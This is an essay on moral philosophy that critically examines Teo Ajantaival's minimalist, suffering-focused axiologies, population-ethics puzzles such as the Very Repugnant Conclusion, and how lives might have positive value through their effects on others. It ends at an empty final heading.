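# Teo Ajantaival on how lives can be worth living if only bads have value of their own

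## Views on which only bads count, and why they seem to rule out lives worth living

Axiology is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what is good or bad and what makes one outcome better than another. Most philosophers who work on it count both goods and bads, such as pleasure and pain, or achievement and failure. A minority count only bads, holding that nothing is good in itself and that one outcome is better than another only because it contains less of something bad, such as suffering. Teo Ajantaival, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for Reducing Suffering, calls such views minimalist.

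If only bads count, nothing is good in itself, and it is hard to see how anyone's life could be worth living. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (2021), Ajantaival argues that a life can be worth living because of the suffering it prevents elsewhere. He gives the details in a companion essay, *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* (2021), and revised the two essays as chapters 3 and 6 of his book *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024).

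### What minimalists deny

A thing has independent value, which philosophers also call intrinsic value, if it has value in itself, apart from its effects. Medicine has value only through what it does to illness. Pleasure is the usual candidate for something good in itself, and pain for something bad in itself. An offsetting view, or "good minus bad" view, recognises independent goods as well as independent bads, and on such a view enough of the good can make up for any amount of the bad. Classical utilitarianism is the best-known example: add up all the pleasure, subtract all the pain, and the higher the result the better. A minimalist keeps only the subtraction. (Some views are neither. Ajantaival mentions philosophers who take pleasure to be good in itself and still deny that it can compensate for suffering.)

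Minimalists disagree about what the bad is. The simplest answer is suffering, and negative utilitarians hold that the less of it there is, the better. In Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, the bad is instead craving, which he defines as a visceral need to change something about one's present experience. A pain that arouses no such need is not bad in itself. So someone absorbed in work is as well off as someone in dreamless sleep, and neither could be better off at that moment. Gloor means this as a theory of how well a moment of experience goes, which leaves room for other aims in a complete morality.

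Minimalists in the tradition of Epicurus hold that the bad is disturbance of body or mind. They explain pleasure as either the relief we feel while a pain or lack is going away, as when a thirsty person drinks, or the settled state of having nothing wrong, which no other pleasure exceeds. That state sounds less modest once one considers that boredom, loneliness, regret, restlessness and the feeling of effort all count as disturbances.

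The philosopher Christoph Fehige starts from preferences. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) he compares a satisfied preference with the absence of that preference and concludes that, other things being equal, they are equally good. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. A frustrated preference makes things worse; a satisfied one only avoids making them worse. Suppose a woman has 100 preferences of equal strength and gets what she wants in 99 cases. On an offsetting count she stands at 99 − 1 = +98. On Fehige's count she stands at −1, and she would gain nothing by acquiring a thousand further wishes and seeing every one of them come true. Peter Singer used a bookkeeping image for the same thought in 1980: to create a preference is to enter a debit in the moral ledger, and to satisfy it merely cancels the debit. (Singer has since moved closer to classical utilitarianism.)

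Fehige also allows that a preference can be frustrated without its owner ever noticing. Tranquilists and Epicurean minimalists don't count unnoticed frustration as bad in itself, because their views are experientialist, meaning that only experiences can be good or bad in themselves. This difference affects whether death can be bad for the person who dies.

Minimalism overlaps with suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, but neither includes the other. Someone who thinks happiness is good in itself, but that relieving agony is far more urgent, has a suffering-focused ethics and is not a minimalist. Fehige is a minimalist about frustration, whether or not anyone feels it, so his theory need not give suffering a special place. Ajantaival's own view belongs to both families. He holds that only experiences matter and that preventing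 unbearable suffering comes first, though he defends minimalism as a broader family of views.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Much of Ajantaival's case for denying that happiness is good in itself comes from population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Derek Parfit noticed that simply adding up welfare leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose members all have lives barely worth living would be better. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the larger population also includes many people with lives of terrible suffering, and it still counts as better.

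Suppose World 1 contains 1,000 people, each with a life at +100. World 2 contains 10,000 people in torment, each at −100, and N people whose lives are barely worth living, each at +1. Simple addition gives World 1 a total of 100,000 and World 2 a total of N − 1,000,000, so World 2 is better if N exceeds 1,100,000. The result doesn't depend on these particular figures. Even with a million times as many people in torment, World 2 would still come out better if N were large enough.

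On a minimalist view, nothing has positive value of its own, so the N lives add no positive value to World 2 and may well make it worse. If the lives in World 1 are free of bads, World 1 has a value of 0 and World 2 has a value of −1,000,000 or lower, so World 1 is better however large N is.

That "if" matters because +100 is a net figure. Suppose each life in World 1 reaches +100 through 2,000 units of good and 1,900 units of bad, while the lives in torment hold just 100 units of bad each and the N lives hold none. A minimalist who simply adds up the bads would count 1,900,000 units in World 1 and 1,000,000 in World 2, and would choose World 2. Ajantaival's claim that every minimalist would prefer the happy world therefore depends on the happy lives containing almost nothing bad.

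Net figures also create a problem for offsetting views. A life with 10,001 units of bliss and 10,000 units of agony has a net value of +1, the same as a quiet life with one unit of contentment and no pain. Ajantaival calls the first a rollercoaster life. If value is simply added up, all N people in World 2 could be living rollercoaster lives and the total would be the same.

How minimalists judge the original Repugnant Conclusion also depends on whether the lives contain any suffering. Parfit first described the people in the enormous population as people who "never suffer". If nothing is wrong in their lives or in those of the small population, both populations have zero value for a minimalist, so neither is better and the choice doesn't look repugnant. If the barely worthwhile lives contain some suffering, as most later writers assume, the small excellent population is better. An empty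 world also has zero value, however, so the minimalist has to say that a thousand ecstatic lives, taken purely for their own sake, are no better than nobody existing at all.

Ajantaival has other reasons for doubting independent goods, including one based on introspection. Someone who looks closely at a pleasant experience may find only relief from some discomfort or want, which is a change for the better but not a positive opposite of suffering. This will not persuade readers who look and find plain delight. The argument from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, by contrast, starts from a judgement that people on both sides tend to share.

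### Adding up trivial amounts

Critics of minimalism instead think people recoil from World 2 because its torment is outweighed only by an enormous number of lives that are each hardly better than nothing. If those N lives were at +100 rather than +1, World 2 would have a higher total than World 1 once there were more than 11,000 of them. A good many people would think it worth having a world with a billion wonderful lives alongside the 10,000 dreadful ones. If so, the fault lies in letting trivial amounts add up without limit, not in independent goods as such. Some minimalists reply that the billion-life version strikes them as just as bad. But then they are relying on a further intuition that their opponents lack, and no longer on the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

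The critics argue that simple addition is a problem for minimalists too. They compare a world of 2,000,000 blissful lives, each with 100 units of good and one unit of bad, with a world that contains only the 10,000 people in torment.

| World | Good minus bad | Bads only |
|---|---|---|
| World 1: 1,000 lives at +100, free of bads | +100,000 | 0 |
| World 2: 10,000 lives at −100 and 2,000,000 at +1, the latter free of bads | +1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
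| 2,000,000 blissful lives with 1 unit of bad each | +198,000,000 | −2,000,000 |
| 10,000 lives at −100 and nobody else | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

By the right-hand column the blissful world is twice as bad as the hell. Hardly anyone can believe that.

Magnus Vinding replies to this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* (2021). He first asks what counts as a unit of bad. Critics often use a pinprick, but a pinprick in the middle of bliss might only lower someone's pleasure from 100 to 90, which involves no suffering. The example works only if each person has a moment that is unpleasant overall. He then describes a reverse case, in which a vast population has the maximum of 100 units of pleasure at every moment except one, when each person feels only 99. Raising that moment to 100 for 2,000,000 people adds 2,000,000 units of pleasure, which by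 simple addition outweighs the 10,000 hellish lives twice over. Vinding calls this "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful" and thinks it much worse than the minimalist's awkward conclusion, which at least reduces someone's misery. I think most readers would be appalled by both.

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argued in 2018 that every plausible axiology faces this sort of problem. Ajantaival (2022) discusses their extended version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*. In this version, for any number of excellent lives, any number of dreadful lives and any tiny amount of welfare, ε, there is some background population and some number of ε-sized improvements such that adding the dreadful lives and making the improvements is better than adding the excellent lives. Each improvement either raises one person's welfare by ε or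 adds one new life worth ε.

The background population is included to challenge views that avoid the simpler conclusions, such as averaging. A crowd of lives at +1 has a low average, so someone who ranks populations by average welfare can reject the original Repugnant Conclusion. But suppose 1,000,000 people already exist at −10. Adding 1,000 people at +100 raises the average to about −9.89, while adding 1,000,000 people at −1 raises it to −5.5, so averaging favours adding the people at −1. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that, for any group of happy people, averaging favours adding some larger group of people with negative welfare instead, if the background population is large enough and its average welfare is below zero.

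Strictly, Budolfson and Spears's definition does not apply to minimalists, who recognise no positive welfare, so Ajantaival constructs the nearest equivalent. Suppose 2,000,000 people each have 2 units of bad, and creating 10,000 lives at −100 would relieve each of them of one unit. Total bad would fall from 4,000,000 to 3,000,000, so a minimalist who simply adds up the bads must approve. Ajantaival concedes this but argues that it is still less repugnant than what offsetting views imply, because the terrible new lives at least bring others relief, and because the figures cannot conceal any rollercoaster lives.

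His scoring is open to question. He leaves the failure to create happy lives off the list of repugnant features because he thinks it seems bad only when we forget to imagine that those lives affect no one else. A critic would put it at the top of the list. Ajantaival also holds that a matching offsetting view shares all of a minimalist view's awkward implications and has others too. This is true only if we describe lives by their bads. A classical utilitarian accepts that a few hellish lives are better than a great many slightly bad ones, but would not count the 2,000,000 blissful lives in the table as slightly bad.

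### Lexical priority

Minimalists can avoid the verdict on the blissful world by replacing simple addition with a ranking that has lexical priority, in which no amount of a lesser bad can outweigh a sufficiently severe one. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then, only among ties, by the second. Each world can be written as a pair, with unbearable suffering first and milder bads second. The blissful world is (0; 2,000,000) and the hell is (1,000,000; 0). The blissful world ranks higher because it has less unbearable suffering, regardless of the milder bads. Vinding regards the objection from the near-perfect paradise as a good reason to adopt such a ranking.

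Offsetting theorists can also use lexical priority. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) quotes a late proposal in which Parfit did so. He proposed that every life worth living is good and that more of them are always better, but that enough people with a high quality of life would be better than any number of people whose lives are much less good. Someone who adds that wonderful lives can outweigh torment, but barely worthwhile lives never can, avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion however large N is. So if minimalists are entitled to lexical priority, the conclusion counts against independent goods only when they are combined with simple addition.

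Ajantaival answers that the device helps the two sides unequally. An offsetting theorist who lets higher pleasures outweigh torment must still approve of adding any number of hellish lives to lift each member of a large enough population from just below the threshold for a higher pleasure to just above it. A brief moment of Mozart, an example from Budolfson and Spears, doesn't seem important in the way a brief moment of extreme suffering does. This is a fair point about that theory, though it will do little to persuade anyone who thinks that whole wonderful lives, rather than moments, outweigh torment.

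Lexical priority also has problems. A minimalist who accepts it must prefer a billion people in barely bearable suffering to one person in unbearable suffering. If there is a sharp line between the two, an almost imperceptible worsening takes a person across it, and then no benefit to anyone else, however large, can compensate. Ajantaival suggests that unbearableness may come in degrees, with a range rather than a sharp line, which makes the break less abrupt but keeps the priority. Risk raises another problem. If the ranking is followed strictly, we must choose between two flavours of ice cream by which carries the smaller chance of unbearable suffering for someone, and consider taste only if the chances are exactly equal.

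The pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects the device altogether in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. The title refers to a well-known test case that compares one person enduring fifty years of torture with an unimaginably large number of people each getting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Bentham's Bulldog argues that enough specks are worse. If that is right, minimalists have to simply add up the bads and accept that the hell is better than the near-perfect paradise.

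*The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, also argues that some suffering is beyond compensation, but it does not start from minimalism. It has two main premises. The first is that some number of deeply miserable lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The second is that adding happy people, however many, makes an outcome worse if enough people with lives not worth living are added with them. If slightly bad lives, in sufficient numbers, can outweigh any happy population, then so can the deeply miserable lives, because they are worse than all the slightly bad ones together. Someone could accept this argument and still think happiness is good in itself, so it does not establish the stronger claim minimalists need, that happiness has no value of its own.

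### The objection from lives worth living

Whatever minimalists gain in population ethics, many philosophers think they lose it again over single lives. Jesper Ryberg and Gustaf Arrhenius raised the point against Fehige, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, lists their papers among the most interesting critiques of his theory. On Fehige's count, a life of one year with every preference satisfied stands at 0. So does a completely fulfilled life of a hundred years. A life of a hundred years with every preference satisfied except one stands below both, and is therefore not worth living. The same reasoning works for suffering, craving or disturbance, and it has three premises:

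1. A life is worth living only if its value is positive.
2. The value of a life is the sum of its contents, that is, of how it goes for the person who lives it.
3. On a minimalist view that sum is never above zero.

It follows that on a minimalist view no life is worth living, and most people would sooner give up the view than accept that.

Ajantaival fully accepts the third premise. He holds that a minimalist must say that a sealed box with no effects on anything outside it cannot have positive value, whatever is inside. He rejects the second premise because he thinks a life has roles as well as contents. That premise looks harmless mainly because philosophers working on population ethics habitually compare lives "all else being equal", meaning that nothing changes except what they state. Applied to lives, the phrase treats each one as having no effect on any other.

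## How a life can be positive through what it does for others

A paramedic with a bad back and poor sleep might experience 40 units of suffering over her lifetime and spare her patients 900. Counting only the contents of her life, its value is −40. Ajantaival also counts the roles of her life, meaning its effects on everything else that matters, which brings the total to +860. For a minimalist, the only other things that matter are the bads in other lives. So her life has positive value because she reduces those bads, however pleasant or unpleasant she finds it.

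### One unit for contents and roles

We can add the two figures because her back pain and her patients' pain are bad in the same way. A minimalist compares suffering with suffering, and so doesn't have to decide, as an offsetting theorist does, how much bliss makes up for how much agony. The sum also doesn't assume that happiness can offset suffering. The 900 units are suffering that never happens, so the world contains less suffering with her in it, whereas creating 900 units of happiness would leave the amount of suffering unchanged.

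Some minimalists give lexical priority to unbearable suffering, which means that no amount of milder suffering can outweigh it. On this view, if the paramedic prevents a single episode of unbearable suffering and has none herself, her life is positive however tiring it is. Ajantaival finds some relief in this, since most daily struggles are easy to bear compared with the most intense pains. But the same priority makes a pleasant life negative if it causes one such episode and prevents none, however much mild suffering it relieves.

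The value of a thing's effects is usually called instrumental value. Ajantaival (2021), in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, prefers to speak of roles or relational value, because "instrumental" suggests that something is being used as a tool and that its value is of a lesser kind. People often relieve suffering without anyone using them for it, or even noticing. And hard training may hurt a little but prevent a great deal of pain later, in which case its effects matter far more than how it feels.

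The new name could cause confusion, though. Some philosophers think a thing can have final value, meaning value for its own sake, because of its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is Abraham Lincoln's pen, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. On this view, the pen and the dress are valuable because of their history, whether or not they have any effects. If helpful lives had final value of this kind, we could credit the paramedic with the 900 units she prevents and then with something extra for being the person who prevented them.

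Ajantaival's view doesn't allow for this extra value. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, is also wary of it because it risks counting the same value twice. If a friendship is good only if it makes the two friends happy, Tucker would assign the value once, to the happy friendship, and not again to the friendship alone.

(Environmental ethicists use "relational value" for something else again, the importance of people's relationships with nature. *'Relational values' is neither a necessary nor justified ethical concept* (2024) argues that their concept is probably redundant. Ajantaival can shrug this off, because he offers the term as another name for an idea that philosophers already have.)

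Ajantaival gives no formula, but his idea fits a simple one:

overall value of a life = value of the world with it − value of the world without it

For a minimalist who adds up bads, the value of a world is minus the total of its bads. (The formula and its numbers are not Ajantaival's.) The world without the paramedic is the one that would actually have existed without her, and somebody else might have taken her job. If her replacement would have spared the patients 880 units, the value of her role falls to +20 and the value of her life is −20.

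### Lives that affect nobody else

Philosophers have a good reason for comparing populations "all else being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* uses the assumption to set aside things like promises and rights, so that welfare alone decides the comparison. Ajantaival objects to how casually people use the phrase. Writers often put it in parentheses or leave it unstated, and readers who overlook it keep imagining ordinary lives.

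Ajantaival gives an example from the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who pictures a vast crowd of people with lives barely worth living may worry that they have too little wellbeing to look after one another for long. Someone else may expect so many people to make more discoveries and therefore have a brighter future. Both are thinking about later effects, but philosophers' diagrams of these populations show the complete outcome, with no further effects to come.

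Ajantaival suspects that the same problem affects how people judge single lives. People who insist that a life can be worth living may have in mind a life like their own, full of people who depend on them. If so, their conviction is poor evidence that the contents of a life can be positive in themselves. He adds that Western culture encourages us to see individuals as self-contained, which might explain why population ethicists neglect minimalism, though it is no reason to think minimalism is true.

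Ajantaival's test case is a life sealed in a box, where it has no effect on others. Its role is therefore worth zero, which leaves only the value of its contents, and for a minimalist that is zero at best.

Many people might accept that the box is no better than an empty one if it holds one person in an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes to a body floating in a tank. But this example also involves loneliness and deception, which people dislike for other reasons. A fairer example puts a whole town in the box. The townspeople love one another, bring up children, write songs and are never in distress. They have an ordinary social life, and only the wall around the town isolates it. A minimalist still has to say that the town is no better than an empty box, which is much harder to accept.

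The other test is Ryberg and Arrhenius's objection to Fehige, which compares a one-year life with no frustrated preferences (0 on his count) to a hundred-year life with one (−1). Ajantaival replies that the order can easily change once we count each life's effects on others. If the infant who lives for a year prevents 3 frustrations in other people's lives and the woman who lives for a century prevents 50, the infant's life is worth +3 and the woman's +49.

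That answers the objection for most real lives that last a century, but not for a woman who spends her century alone on an island, delighted with nearly all of it and helping no one. Ajantaival is willing to say that the flawless year and never having existed are both better than her century, and he denies that this has to be counterintuitive. He points out that, however she felt, other people would live as if she had never existed. The obvious reply is that the century mattered to her. Ryberg and Arrhenius were criticising a theory of welfare, which is a theory of how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and her effects on other people can't settle that.

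Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of "worth living". In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee calls a life worth living if its intrinsic value for the person living it is above zero. The paramedic's 900 units are irrelevant under this definition. For Lee, the goods a life contains can make it worth living, such as pleasure, satisfied desires or knowledge, depending on one's theory of welfare.

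Lee rejects the idea, which Thomas Nagel defended, that being alive is good in itself, apart from anything that happens in a life. If this extra value grows steadily with the length of the life, then an endless life of neutral experience, with no pleasure, desire or knowledge, is better than an excellent life of normal length. If every life instead gets the same fixed bonus, then a life consisting of one minute of horrific suffering is worth living, provided the suffering is slightly less bad than the bonus is good. Lee argues that every other version of the idea has one of these two problems, and concludes that being alive is in itself neutral.

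A minimalist can agree with that conclusion but not with Lee's argument for it, which relies on the judgement that the excellent life is better than the grey eternity. A minimalist has to deny that judgement when the two lives are considered in isolation. For a minimalist, neither life contains anything of positive value, so the excellent life is at best equal to the grey eternity, and it is worse if it includes one bad afternoon.

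### Whole communities

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people in the world. Each suffers 2 units but would suffer 10 without the other. The contents of Ana's life are worth −2, and its role is worth +8 because she spares Ben 8 units of suffering. Her life is therefore worth +6 overall, and so is Ben's.

| World | Ana | Ben | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | – | 0 |
| Ana alone | −10 | – | – | −10 |
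| Ana and Ben | −2 | −2 | – | −4 |
| Outsiders without the pair | – | – | −50 | −50 |
| Outsiders with the pair | −2 | −2 | −30 | −34 |

Yet a world with just the two of them has a value of −4, which is worse than a world with nobody, even though each life is worth +6 when the other person exists. If Ana comes into existence first, she lowers the world's value from 0 to −10, and Ben then raises it to −4. The first life is worth −10 and the second +6, whoever comes first. Adding +6 to +6 credits each of them with relieving the other's loneliness, but there would have been no loneliness to relieve if neither had existed. Averaged over the two orders of arrival, each life is worth −2, which is the value of its own contents.

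The figures can also be too low. Suppose two neighbours look in on an old man every day, and either would find him after a fall and spare him 20 units. Taken alone, each neighbour's visits are worth 0, because the other would have come anyway, but together their visits are worth +20.

One critic made a similar complaint about Ajantaival's essay. The relationships in a community may make each member's life worth living, in the sense that the others would be worse off without it. But the minimalist still seems committed to saying that the whole rich web of relationships is worse than nothing, which the critic finds dispiriting. The critic is right about Ana and Ben.

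Ajantaival replies that people's actions have effects well beyond their own community, including on farmed and wild animals and on how much suffering there will be in the future. The outsiders in the table stand for everyone affected outside the community. They suffer 50 units without the pair and 30 with them, so the pair's existence raises the world's value from −50 to −34, a gain of 16. A minimalist can therefore hold that a community makes the world better. Whether a real community does so depends on whether it reduces outsiders' suffering by more than its own members suffer.

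But the reply works only while there are outsiders. Ana, Ben and the outsiders have a combined total of −34. If the group includes every being that will ever be able to suffer, nobody is left for it to help, and for a minimalist its total can't be above zero. Ajantaival says that the assumption of "all else being equal" is practically always false. It is false for individual lives, towns and countries, but it holds for all sentient beings taken together, who are in the same position as the town in the sealed box. So the critic's charge fails against particular communities but succeeds against the whole, where a minimalist can imagine nothing better than an empty world, and only a world where nothing is wrong would be as good.

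Ajantaival also points out that minimalists avoid a different gloomy thought, that it would be a tragedy if the universe never filled up with happy beings. He doubts that how gloomy a view is should count for much, since we wouldn't revise an estimate of the risk of some catastrophe because we found it depressing. This is a reasonable answer to someone who merely dislikes the conclusion, but the critic also finds it incredible, because almost everybody talks and acts as if enough happiness can be worth some suffering.

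In response, Ajantaival mentions a small online survey in which more than 40 percent of respondents said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. That is a large share, but people can refuse to accept extreme suffering and still think happiness is worth an hour of boredom, or simply better than nothing.

The critic thinks isolated cases are the right way to compare theories anyway. They show where two theories differ, while practical detail makes it hard to tell what our judgement is based on. Adding such detail would probably also make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept, and the critic doesn't consider that much of a defence of the conclusion.

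The critic has the stronger argument about method. Ajantaival himself uses isolated cases when he raises the Very Repugnant Conclusion against offsetting views, so he can't dismiss such cases when they count against his own view. His argument is stronger when he asks people to check that they have really imagined the isolation. He also says that the usual diagrams, which show each group's welfare as a bar, leave out hidden bars for what each life does for others. This point helps when we judge one life. But in a diagram of a complete population, the height of somebody's bar already includes whatever people do for each other, so a second set of bars would count the same relief twice.

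### Few or harmful roles

Roles can also be negative. A contented man might suffer 5 units in his life, spare others 20 through his kindness, and cause 60 through his purchases and work, mostly to animals he never sees. His role is then −40 and his life comes to −45. An offsetting theorist would count the same harms but could weigh the man's happiness against them, and might well reach a positive total. Roles matter on any theory that counts everyone's welfare, but for a minimalist they are the only thing that can count in a life's favour.

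Ajantaival accepts that many people's habits cause a lot of suffering, and that only the most fortunate can choose their work and purchases to minimize it. He denies that a suffering-focused view implies that people should give up on lives that cause or contain a lot of suffering. Countless others face the same difficulties, and even a small success may show them something they didn't know was possible. He adds that nobody has to endure every hardship in order to become an inspiring story. If the contented man cuts the harm he causes from 60 to 35, the change is worth +25, which is a good reason to make it, even though his life as a whole still stands at −20.

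A negative total doesn't mean he ought to die, either. The formula compares a world where he lives with one where he never existed. His death now would be a different event with its own effects, including other people's grief.

The harder cases are people with few roles. Someone who is ill and alone for most of her life might suffer 30 units and spare others 10, which puts her at −20. Many readers will dislike a theory on which the worth of her life depends on how useful she is. Ajantaival answers that all beings count primarily because they can suffer, and that no one exists to serve as a tool for a favoured few. This secures her claim to help, since her 30 units matter as much as anybody's. But it doesn't make her life worth living, and she is exactly the sort of person whose life one would want a theory to count as worth living.

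This doesn't show that the typical life is positive, and Ajantaival concludes only that a life can be. The arithmetic allows everyone alive to have a positive life, as Ana and Ben both do. But Ajantaival's remark that roles can be much bigger than contents applies equally to harmful roles.

Other minimalists seem to expect a life's effects on others to be harmful. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who also denies that there is any positive welfare, wrote in 2024 that adding beings never makes things better in itself. This is compatible with Ajantaival's point that a life can be positive through its effects. But Knutsson's considerations against creating someone include the harm the new being will or might cause, as well as its own future suffering. To show that most lives are positive, Ajantaival would need estimates of how much suffering people cause and prevent, including among animals and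 in the distant future. The effects in the distant future could be larger than all the others combined, and they are the hardest to predict.

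## What enjoyment, freedom, friendship and learning do to reduce suffering

Ajantaival offers no such estimates, but he describes the kinds of effects they would include. In his companion essay on positive roles, he takes ten things that people commonly value for their own sake, including freedom, enjoyment, friendship and learning, and explains how each can reduce suffering. He is answering the objection that anyone who puts suffering first has to neglect the experiences that make life enjoyable.

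Most suffering-focused views can explain why friendship and freedom matter by recognising goods other than reducing suffering. Ajantaival considers the hardest case, a minimalist view on which suffering is the only bad. He argues that people with this view may value friendship or freedom for different reasons than other consequentialists (people who judge actions by their results), but not necessarily any less in practice.

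### "Merely instrumental"

On this view all ten values are instrumental. Ajantaival distrusts the word "instrumental" because it suggests a tool and a lesser kind of value, and because it makes indirect effects seem easier to grasp than they are. It is hard to list everything a hammer is good for, and much harder to say how much suffering people avoid because they can generally count on one another not to use force. He concludes that even someone who cares only about suffering should treat many widely held values as sound rules of thumb, and examine their effects only when the values conflict or lead to odd results in unusual cases.

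But this last point makes his own task harder. If we can't trace all the effects of a friendship or a social norm, we can't easily tell how much good it does or be sure that it does more good than harm.

### The ten values and their limits

Some of the ten values protect people and animals from harm, some build a person's capacity to help, and some make it easier for people to work together.

Personal autonomy is the clearest example of something that protects people from suffering. People often suffer simply because they can't run their own lives. People who are free can also defend their plans against mismanagement by others, and can organise and speak up when those in power become corrupt. Ajantaival grants that people sometimes use their freedom to do harm, but he thinks broad restrictions could cause far more suffering, because people who claim to know better so often abuse their power.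 He accepts some familiar limits, such as letting others decide for a patient who can't make an informed choice and letting the state stop someone from severely harming other people.

His support for stable ecosystems is more surprising, because he believes that most wild animals endure fates nobody would accept for a pet or a child. He wants to protect ecosystems mainly because people with very different values depend on them for most of their long-term goals. Attacking ecosystems for the animals' sake would cause conflict, which could make the long-term future more ruthless. So he would rather seek agreement on how to help individual animals within existing ecosystems. But he opposes spreading wild-animal suffering to other planets, and thinks even a small chance of that is a serious concern. If people no longer needed ecosystems to live in peace, his case for keeping them would be much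 weaker, which few conservationists would be happy with.

Ajantaival treats wellbeing as a resource, and enjoyment helps mostly by building people's capacity for useful work. People under heavy stress can fall into a downward spiral and need years to recover the habits and energy that such work requires. It therefore makes sense to keep a safe distance from burnout, and any uplifting experience can help. People who work on extreme suffering also need ways to take their minds off it, because thinking about it is distressing.

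In an invented example, a charity worker works 60 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and burns out for good after 3 years, having worked 9,000 hours. His colleague works 35 hours a week, also for 50 weeks a year, and passes his total early in her sixth year. Her free evenings help her keep going for 20 years, by which time she has worked 35,000 hours. If every hour of work prevents the same amount of suffering, she prevents almost four times as much as he does.

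The result depends heavily on how long burnout lasts, though. If the first worker recovers after 2 years and then works 35 hours a week for the remaining 15, he ends up with 35,250 hours, slightly more than his colleague. (A minimalist would also have to count the burnout itself, which could mean two years of misery.)

Rest, too, helps only up to a point. If the colleague could have worked 45 hours a week for 20 years without harm, her shorter week meant 10,000 fewer hours of help. Ajantaival accepts that at some point wellbeing is no longer the main limit on what a person can do. He also says that the most helpful life may include great difficulties and doesn't always need much pleasure.

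He defends play and curiosity in a similar way. Most people pick up social skills without knowing how they will use them in ten years, and someone who kept asking how each game reduces suffering would learn less from it. Arguing about politics with friends lets people make mistakes before they argue in public, where a bad argument can do damage. But he doesn't value endless learning or recreation for its own sake, and he thinks people should eventually apply what they have learned to serious problems.

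People who overcome a difficulty or learn to see it more calmly, perhaps with help from the Stoics or Buddhists, can show others a way through it. Wide experience, including what people get from novels, helps them understand what others need and therefore which reforms others would accept.

Ajantaival thinks community matters partly because loneliness hurts and can affect how people treat others. Someone with strong unmet needs may have little attention to spare for strangers, and entrenched anger can lead people to discount others' suffering or even want it. He also expects reducing suffering to take decades of work by people from many fields, who will need some sense of community to stay together. A shared sense of meaning, such as compassion for all sentient beings or the hope of a just world, can motivate people who don't respond to talk of duty.

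Cultural diversity helps because old traditions may contain ways of coping with suffering that scientists have barely studied, and because outsiders notice what a like-minded group has missed. Ajantaival respects other cultures, but not practices such as ritual violence.

### Evidence for the causal claims

Each of these defences relies on a claim about cause and effect. Ajantaival cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, to show that the need for autonomy is strong and universal. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, totalling 12,906 people. People who felt more autonomous also tended to report higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

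That figure combines pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life and the absence of unpleasant feelings, and on Ajantaival's assumption only the unpleasant feelings matter in themselves. The correlation between autonomy and unpleasant feelings alone, including depression, anxiety and stress, was −0.38. Squaring it shows that differences in autonomy statistically account for about 14 percent of the differences in how bad people feel. But all the studies relied on self-reports, and the correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs, since misery can also make people feel trapped.

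The evidence for universality is also limited. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the United States and East Asia, but they had only a 41 percent chance of detecting a small difference, and they studied no other regions.

They also couldn't separate people who merely lacked autonomy from people whose autonomy others actively frustrated. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) made that distinction in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, which pooled the results of 90 reports on schoolchildren. Ill-being had a correlation of 0.34 with frustrated autonomy and −0.25 with satisfied autonomy. This is closer to the evidence Ajantaival's argument needs, because it connects suffering with control by others and not only with a lack of choice. But these are correlations, which don't show that control causes suffering, and they may be weaker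 than reported because Vite and colleagues found signs that weak results had gone unpublished.

Ajantaival cites two more meta-analyses on the value of novels. The one by Mumper and Gerrig pooled correlational studies. According to *Adolescent leisure reading and its longitudinal association with prosocial behavior*, they found that fiction readers rated themselves barely more empathetic than other people (a correlation of 0.07) but did somewhat better at working out what others think and feel (0.21).

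Dodell-Feder and Tamir's 2018 meta-analysis compared people who had just read fiction with people who had read nonfiction or nothing. According to *Reading about minds*, the fiction readers scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on tests of social understanding. That would put the average fiction reader ahead of about 56 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if fiction had no effect. Some attempts to repeat the best-known experiments failed, and critics doubt that one short text could lastingly improve such a broad skill. Ajantaival warns that psychologists rely too much on Western participants, and Takahashi, Himichi and colleagues noted in *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?* (2023) that researchers had run these experiments only in Western countries.

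A newer meta-analysis, Chang's *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (2026), pooled 14 results from 12 studies and found a slightly larger average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations. The gains were mainly in understanding what others think, and less consistent in sharing their feelings or helping them. Chang also notes that empathy can favour one's own group, or even accompany enjoyment of someone else's pain. People who read faces well may use that skill to help others or to cheat them, so Ajantaival would still need to show that people use their social understanding to reduce suffering.

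Many of the other claims rest on argument alone. Ajantaival cites no studies of burnout, and his discussion of community cites only a tweet. His claims about ecosystems and the long-term future rely largely on essays by other writers who give priority to suffering. Nobody needs a study to believe that loneliness is painful, but it is much less obvious that people with close friends do more for strangers or animals. Friendship would need effects like these to matter much beyond the friends themselves.

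### Suspicious convergence

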